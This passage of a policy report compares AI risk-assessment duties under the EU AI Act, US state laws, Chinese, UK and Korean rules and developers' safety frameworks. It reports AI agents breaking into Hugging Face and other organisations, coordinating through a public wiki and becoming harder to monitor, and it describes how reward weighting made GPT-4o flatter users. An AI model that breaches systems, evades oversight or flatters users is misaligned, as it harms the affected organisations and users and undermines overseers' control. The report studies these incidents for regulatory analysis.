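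But the Act probably would not require the developer to find out who is right. Developers have to assess risks such as biological weapons only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and ESM3 probably isn't general-purpose. According to the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude models trained only for a narrow field such as chess or the weather.

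The Act is less clear than the guidelines. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should count as general if it learned from a large amount of data in a certain way. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider when it classifies a model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

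ESM3 also falls below the computation threshold for systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues say the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a ninth of that threshold. That is probably a mistake. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, so the smallest version would have had to go through its 771 billion pieces of data about 165 times. The figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The smallest version, which anyone can download, may therefore fall short even of the 10²³ operations in the guidelines, which would put it further outside the rules than Qureshi and colleagues suggest.

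The Act's duties depend on how general a model is and how much computation went into it, neither of which reliably indicates a particular dangerous ability. As a result, the developer of a large chatbot must test whether it helps with biological weapons, even if it is mediocre at designing proteins, while the developer of a specialised tool that may be far better at designing them has no such duty.

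### Who signed the code

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer of a model in the class. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small and don't make models that the safety chapter would cover.

xAI signed only that chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. It was therefore committed to the code's method of finding risks, with intimate images among its examples, before the scandal over Grok's fake nudes on X.

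Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025 and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory either.

A company that hasn't signed the code has to find its own way to comply with the Act. It isn't bound by the code's list of four risks, but it would have trouble convincing the AI Office that weapons or cyberattacks are not systemic risks. It has even more freedom than signatories over harms such as discrimination, because it hasn't promised to consider the five types of risk.

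Following the code is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the law, but according to the code's introduction, it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Hacker and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that companies that follow the code benefit from a presumption of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

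The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

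Several incidents then drew attention to loss of control. Besides the breaches of Hugging Face and three other organisations, Cornelißen reports that OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and that researchers linked OpenAI agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not disclose when. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The spokesperson said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and raised the possibility of recalling a model in extreme cases.

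OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

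Officials have publicly described questions about security, outside testing, monitoring and loss of control, but none about discrimination, dependence or other harms that a developer would have to find through the open search. So far, attention has stayed on the four specified risks, as Hacker and colleagues worried it would, though it is early and a regulator has good reason to start with models that have broken into other organisations' computers.

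The AI Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results for itself.

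The formal investigations the Commission is reportedly preparing could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

Such a case would test whether the duty to assess risks covers internal research. The Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the exemption protects the companies because the breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

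The companies have the more obvious argument, since the exemption expressly covers testing models before release. But Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened their position by signing the code, which commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the code can't extend the law. If the exemption prevails, developers would have to assess the risk of losing control of models they sell, but not of models they are still testing, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

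## What do laws outside the EU require developers to assess?

Few laws outside the EU make a developer assess misuse, design and capabilities together. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their models, and a separate California law requires companies to assess how companion chatbots affect children. China regulates chatbots that people form emotional bonds with. The UK regulates online services that could expose people to illegal or harmful content. A single South Korean act covers both powerful models and sensitive uses of AI.

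### What counts as a catastrophe in three US states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, came first. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

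- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including fraud) if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The first involves both misuse and capability. The second can start when a criminal sets a model to work and leaves it running, or without anyone telling the model to commit a crime. The list omits harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU's code of practice must always assess.

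The condition about human oversight excludes a lot of misuse. If a gang has a model write malware but directs each stage of the attack itself, the gang is probably supervising the model, so the attack doesn't count, however much damage it does. The single-incident requirement excludes more. If a fraud ring used a chatbot to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 pensioners, the victims would lose $2 billion, but through many separate scams run by people.

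Ordinary design harms fall outside the definition. For example, it wouldn't cover 60 people seriously injuring themselves after a chatbot's flattery worsened their delusions. The number of injuries would exceed the threshold, but each would be a separate incident, and flattery isn't on the list. A design choice matters only if it contributes to a listed catastrophe, for example by giving an AI agent tools it could use to attack a power grid.

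SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose model. This rule about marginal risk is clearer than the EU's. A developer may compare its model with a library or a website but not with a rival's chatbot, so companies can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to each other's models. The exclusion covers only information, and a model that works out why someone's experiment keeps failing may give help that no website offers.

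New York and Illinois use the same definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. All three apply to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of such a model only has to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

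### What the three states make developers do

The three laws specify which harms a large developer must assess but let it choose the methods and thresholds. The developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and then follow that framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and their results.

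New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each part of its framework, while California's law requires it to describe only its approach. The Act also creates an office that can add reporting and publication requirements. The office could use that power to get more information about catastrophic risks, but the power doesn't obviously let it add new kinds of harm to those developers must assess.

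The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect at the start of 2027, when large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts. From the start of 2028, they must also have a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. A company that assessed biological weapons very well could pass without assessing emotional dependence, because the law doesn't require it to.

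All three states expressly require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to send the authorities a summary, normally every three months. The AI Act is less clear, and lawyers still dispute whether its duty covers models that a company is only testing or using internally.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" generally requires that death, bodily injury or a catastrophe has actually happened. As far as is known, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models caused none of these, so it would count only if the models had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's lawmakers narrowed the duty through amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according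 to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers must report within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

### California's rules on companion chatbots

Two weeks after SB 53, California enacted SB 243, which regulates a product, the companion chatbot. It defines this as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, because they are used for much more than that.

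SB 243 requires specific safeguards but no risk assessment. A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, it must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. The original law came closest to addressing dependence by requiring companies to remind users they knew to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

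In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. This would have added a capability test to a product law.

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it.

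SB 1119 requires an assessment of design harm. Before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use, it must assess the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" with respect to them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists four types of harm that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe, foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
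- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination

The company must summarise its evaluations of these harms and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must also take reasonable measures against any risk it finds.

The assessment became less demanding as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions collected by CalMatters (2026) required a yearly assessment of the "likelihood" of each harm. The final law requires the results of "any evaluation" and doesn't mention likelihood. A company might therefore report how often its chatbot gives bad answers in tests without ever estimating how many children those answers could hurt. Lawmakers also dropped a general duty to make sure a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors.

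The specific safeguards are stricter. By default, the chatbot can't send a child push notifications or remember details from earlier conversations, and the child can use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although companies may leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have controls to stop it from weakening other safeguards. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, simulating romantic interest or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

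If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. Because the helpline is enough at this stage, Lecher overstates the requirement in writing that companies will have to alert parents whenever a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A separate provision requires companies to notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

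SB 1119 therefore regulates the memory and flattery of the invented chatbot from the first section. But the man who has stopped calling his friends is an adult, so the company doesn't have to assess how the chatbot affects him. A company that keeps children out doesn't have to do the assessment. One that chooses not to determine its users' ages must apply the children's safeguards to everyone, which would give adults some protection too.

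The law also covers a little misuse. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making sexual deepfakes when the user is a child, including deepfakes of other people. This could protect a girl if a classmate asks for a fake nude of her, but not if an adult does.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China issued its final rules on human-like AI on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). These services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits.

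IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that China's earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data protection. Companion apps raised different worries, including emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older adults. California's assessment covers older adults only if they use a product that treats all users as children.

China's rules cover design as well as content. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes Article 10 of the final measures as a design requirement. The government's December 2025 consultation draft would have required companies to be able to warn users about dependence, and barred them from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a person to take over the conversation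 when a user explicitly threatened suicide.

A separate set of rules, issued in March 2026, comes closer to requiring a general risk assessment. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Experts must also review some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. Together, the two sets of rules can cover a product that makes healthy adults dependent on it. No American law discussed here requires a company to assess that risk.

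The measures are meant to safeguard national security and the public interest as well as protect users, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A company in China may therefore have to restrict a chatbot for political reasons unrelated to its users' health.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 resembles the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires platforms and search services to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content or that criminals will use the service to commit offences such as fraud. Services that children are likely to use must carry out a second assessment, which covers content that is harmful to children, including material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

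Both assessments must cover the design of the service. The one for children must also cover features that affect how much children use it, such as videos that play automatically. But the Act is mainly about harmful content, and a chatbot that is always available and always agrees can make someone dependent on it without producing any sentence that is harmful by itself.

The Act also covers only some chatbots. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, said it applies if users can share a chatbot's output with other users, or if the chatbot searches several websites. Services that can generate pornography must check users' ages. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web is largely exempt from the duty to assess risks. Because of this gap, when Ofcom investigated X over Grok's sexualised images in early 2026, it said it couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok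 service had created them.

In February 2026 the British government announced that it would make all chatbots follow the Act's rules on illegal content, and it proposed using its Crime and Policing Bill to give ministers the power to amend the Act. That power would not require developers to assess anything until ministers used it. Even then, if the extension covered only illegal content, it would apply to a chatbot that makes child abuse images but not to one that isolates a lonely adult.

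### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, companies whose systems took at least 10²⁶ operations to train must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and monitor safety incidents. Unlike the American states' laws, the Act doesn't limit this duty to a list of catastrophes. The duty can therefore cover harms from product design, but the Act gives developers little guidance on which ones to look for.

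A second set of duties applies to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Companies must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and make an effort to assess the impact on fundamental rights, a weaker duty than having to assess it. Like the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, these duties fit a specialised hiring tool better than a general chatbot.

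The Act also requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label its output. Fines are low, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

Two guides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, show how much the choice of scope matters.

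*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) asks developers to predict how someone might deliberately use a model to cause harm, measure the risk, and make sure it is under control before release. Its examples include biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. Capability matters because it determines what an attacker could do. The guide does not cover harm to people who use a chatbot as the company intended.

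NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1) lists 12 risks, including weapons, cybersecurity, false statements, bias, privacy and environmental damage. The entry on how people and AI work together covers overreliance and "emotional entanglement". Because the profile covers misuse, design and capabilities, it is a better checklist than AI 800-1 for a company starting an assessment. AI 800-1 goes into much more depth on the risks it does cover.

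NIST finalized AI 600-1 in July 2024. It published public drafts of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and January 2025 but has not finalized it. Neither guide is binding. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the broader framework on which AI 600-1 is based. AI 600-1, the wider of the two guides, is therefore also more exposed to political change.

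### Do other countries separate catastrophes from products?

California has separate laws for AI catastrophes and AI consumer products, and other legislators outside the EU may divide the subject the same way.

| Law or guidance | Who it covers | Misuse | Design | Capability | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Weapons; serious crimes that a model commits unsupervised | Only as a cause of a catastrophe | Weapons, unsupervised crime, loss of control | Risk assessment by the developer's own method |
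| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Hardly | Self-harm, chatbots that seem human | No | Specific safeguards |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots that children can use | Some, such as deepfakes that children request | Yes, for children | Not separately | Risk assessment and specific safeguards |
| China's 2026 measures | Human-like services for emotional interaction | Not the main concern | Yes, including dependence | No | Specific safeguards; separate rules require ethics reviews |
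| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search services, including some chatbots | Yes, including fraud | Yes, mainly where it affects exposure to content | No | Risk assessment and safeguards |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The largest systems; high-impact AI | Possible, but not listed | Possible, especially in high-impact AI | Yes, without a list | Risk assessment, oversight and labels |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Developers of powerful models | Yes | No | As a means of misuse | Nothing; it recommends a risk assessment |
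| NIST AI 600-1 | Any organisation that uses or develops generative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing; it recommends ways to manage risks |

California passed a law for each half within two weeks, and a company could comply fully with one while ignoring every harm the other covers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 belong to the first half. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's focus on catastrophes with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

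The description is accurate for California and for the template that New York and Illinois adopted, but it fits other countries less well. South Korea regulates powerful models and everyday uses in the same act. The UK requires one assessment to cover both criminals and product features, but doesn't deal with dangerous capabilities. China's measures resemble a product law, but the accompanying ethics rules apply to AI work much more generally. Product laws can also require more than specific safeguards, as SB 1119 does by requiring a risk assessment.

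Where legislators do make this division, some common harms fall outside both kinds of law. Fraud is the largest group of deliberate AI incidents on record, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would cover it only if a model, acting unsupervised, caused more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 serious casualties in a single incident. SB 1119 covers financial harm only when it results from a child's own use of a companion chatbot. A developer could comply with all of these laws without assessing how much its model helps an ordinary scammer who targets adults.

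## What do developers assess in practice?

Large AI developers test for harm from misuse, product design and model capabilities, but their formal release thresholds mostly concern severe dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They usually handle ordinary misuse, such as fraud, through usage policies and monitoring. Their checks for harms from product design have been the weakest. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

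### Which risks can hold back a release

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tracks, what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply, and who makes the decision. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared five companies' frameworks with the EU's code of practice. It found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new documents.

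| Framework | Risks it covers with thresholds or tiers | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Left to other policies |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Listed, but without tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | No threshold |
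| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Covered |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | Covered as misuse |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (July 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Not covered |
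| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Catastrophic malicious use, loss of control | Deceiving users is a listed tendency |

Reaching a threshold rarely stops a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release instead of cancelling it.

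OpenAI's earlier rule also allowed the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. When the company changed its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) described the earlier rule as a promise not to release any model above "medium risk", but OpenAI rated that risk after applying its safeguards. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs.

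Anthropic has moved further from automatic limits. It once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the safeguards the company plans to use from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

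Anthropic's chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" now decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and an independent trust must also approve it. With that approval, Anthropic can still release a model when it considers the total risk from the industry's models high.

All these thresholds are set for very large harms. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. xAI measures harm by expected deaths and economic damage. It published its framework four months before Grok began generating undressed images of people on X. Those images would add little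 to either measure, however many people they hurt.

The frameworks improve on the AI Act in one respect, by setting a baseline for judging how much risk a new model adds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Because the baseline is fixed, every later increase in risk counts towards the total.

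Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends on both a system's capabilities and how people use it. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system can act alone and deceive people well enough to carry out sabotage. A model that is below the threshold when used in a chat window could therefore exceed it when used to help train its successor.

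### What the law added to the frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks because their own priorities differ from their legal duties. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws such as California's SB 53 and to follow the EU's code. This framework uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the threshold in OpenAI's other framework, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework in similar terms and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy to state what it thinks best practice should be.

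These laws seem to have widened what both companies formally assess. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which have no separate threshold in its voluntary policy even though they feature heavily in its misuse reports. OpenAI's voluntary framework leaves nuclear and radiological weapons to further research, while its legal framework includes them in the tiers for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI gives priority to testing biological capabilities because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It also says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

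Neither company has gone much beyond the legal minimum, however. OpenAI's framework covers exactly the four risks that the EU's code makes compulsory, and so does Anthropic's, as the company describes it. Both companies may have considered other risks and decided that those didn't meet the legal definition. But there is no sign yet in their public documents that the code's open-ended search for other risks has added any harm that could block a release.

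The Future of Life Institute had already noted that some developers gave little detail on how they look for new kinds of risk. In 2025, neither Anthropic's policy nor xAI's framework set out a specific procedure for finding such risks before release. Meta's framework was more concrete and described workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and ways they might come about. Those workshops can identify unfamiliar catastrophes but would miss common, moderate harms.

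Companies do test for less extreme harms. Anthropic lists discrimination, child safety and election integrity among the subjects it studies, and its testers check whether they can get Claude to help with fraud or incitement to violence. Outside experts help it test its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's overview of this work doesn't specify any result that would stop a release, so outsiders can't easily tell how much a bad result would matter.

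### Where companies put manipulation

Companies have disagreed about manipulation more than about any other risk on the EU's list. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four categories in its first framework, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Three months later, the EU's code required signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI signed it.

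OpenAI has only partly restored harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists the risk, but OpenAI estimates probability and severity only for the other three and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". This looks like a gap in compliance, because signatories must assess all four. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing the model beforehand.

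This is a good argument for influence operations. A request for fifty posts about pensions may come from a campaign volunteer or a troll farm, and a developer may have to watch the accounts for several weeks to find out which. But the argument fails when a chatbot manipulates its user, as companion apps do when they make people feel guilty for saying goodbye. Testers can look for that in simulated conversations before anyone is exposed to it. The examples in OpenAI's definition are all coordinated campaigns, so the company treats manipulation mainly as misuse and gives little attention to manipulation that results from design.

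Other companies have made different choices. In 2025 Anthropic consulted experts and concluded that highly persuasive AI was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its policy, though its compliance framework now covers manipulation. Google DeepMind included manipulation in its thresholds in September 2025. Writing such a threshold doesn't show that a company can reliably measure whether a model has crossed it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that tests for harmful manipulation were still at an early stage, while those for cybersecurity were quite mature.

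### How an update made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

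The cause lay in the last stage of training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores each one with "reward signals" that measure things such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

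An invented example shows how this could happen. A user plans to quit a secure job to sell ice sculptures. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 with users, while a gushing answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If it has only half the weight, the gushing answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards gushing even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot.

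OpenAI had several layers of checks, but few of them looked for harm to an ordinary user.

| What OpenAI checked | Main source of harm | Role in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model helps malicious users | Misuse | Could block it |
| Whether a frontier model could enable cyberattacks or biological weapons | Capability | Could block it |
| How the model answers questions about suicide or health | Design | Part of the safety checks |
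| Whether it hallucinates or deceives | Design | Mostly used to track progress |
| Whether it flatters users | Design | No specific test |
| Whether users come to rely on it emotionally | Design | Research only |

The new version did well in standard tests of its behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the update and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. But the A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn those ratings, so a more flattering model would look better.

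Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

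The episode is a clear case of design harm. OpenAI had chosen the reward signals and their weights, though it had not meant to make the model flattering. The people affected were not misusing ChatGPT, and the model had not gained a dangerous new ability. The extent of the update's lasting harm is unknown because it was fully available for only a few days and OpenAI did not measure its effects on people's lives.

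Outsiders could hardly have spotted the gap in the tests. OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards, the reports developers publish with a new model, but it writes these only for big launches. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and it later admitted that it had put too little in the release notes.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. That policy would have changed the decision in April, when testers' impressions were the only warning. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and publish known limitations with each one.

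OpenAI acknowledged that it had been slow to notice how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In the October 2025 post that estimated how many users showed signs of distress, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

This brings some of the most important design harms into the release process. OpenAI still treats them less strictly than biological weapons, because its frameworks contain no tiers or public limit for emotional reliance. It could therefore release a model that does worse on the emotional reliance test than the previous one without breaking any rule it has published.

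OpenAI has also changed how it classifies risks in the Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions. The old version listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions as sources of risk. The new one lists harmful instructions from users or developers, manipulation by third parties, and failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz regrets that the last category merges misaligned goals with simple errors, since the two need different remedies.

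Neither list includes product design. This is partly reasonable because the Model Spec describes how a model should behave, and a model can't redesign the product it runs in. But excessive agreement would now count as a failure that originates with the model, even though in April 2025 it came from the company's choice of reward signals. If OpenAI used the same categories to assess its products, it might look for the fault in the model instead of in its own decisions.

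### What public benchmarks cover

Company documents describe what developers intend to test. Another way to study coverage is to look at the benchmarks developers report. *Bench-2-CoP*, discussed in the first section, found that popular benchmarks mostly concern hallucination and unreliability and never test for abilities such as evading human oversight.

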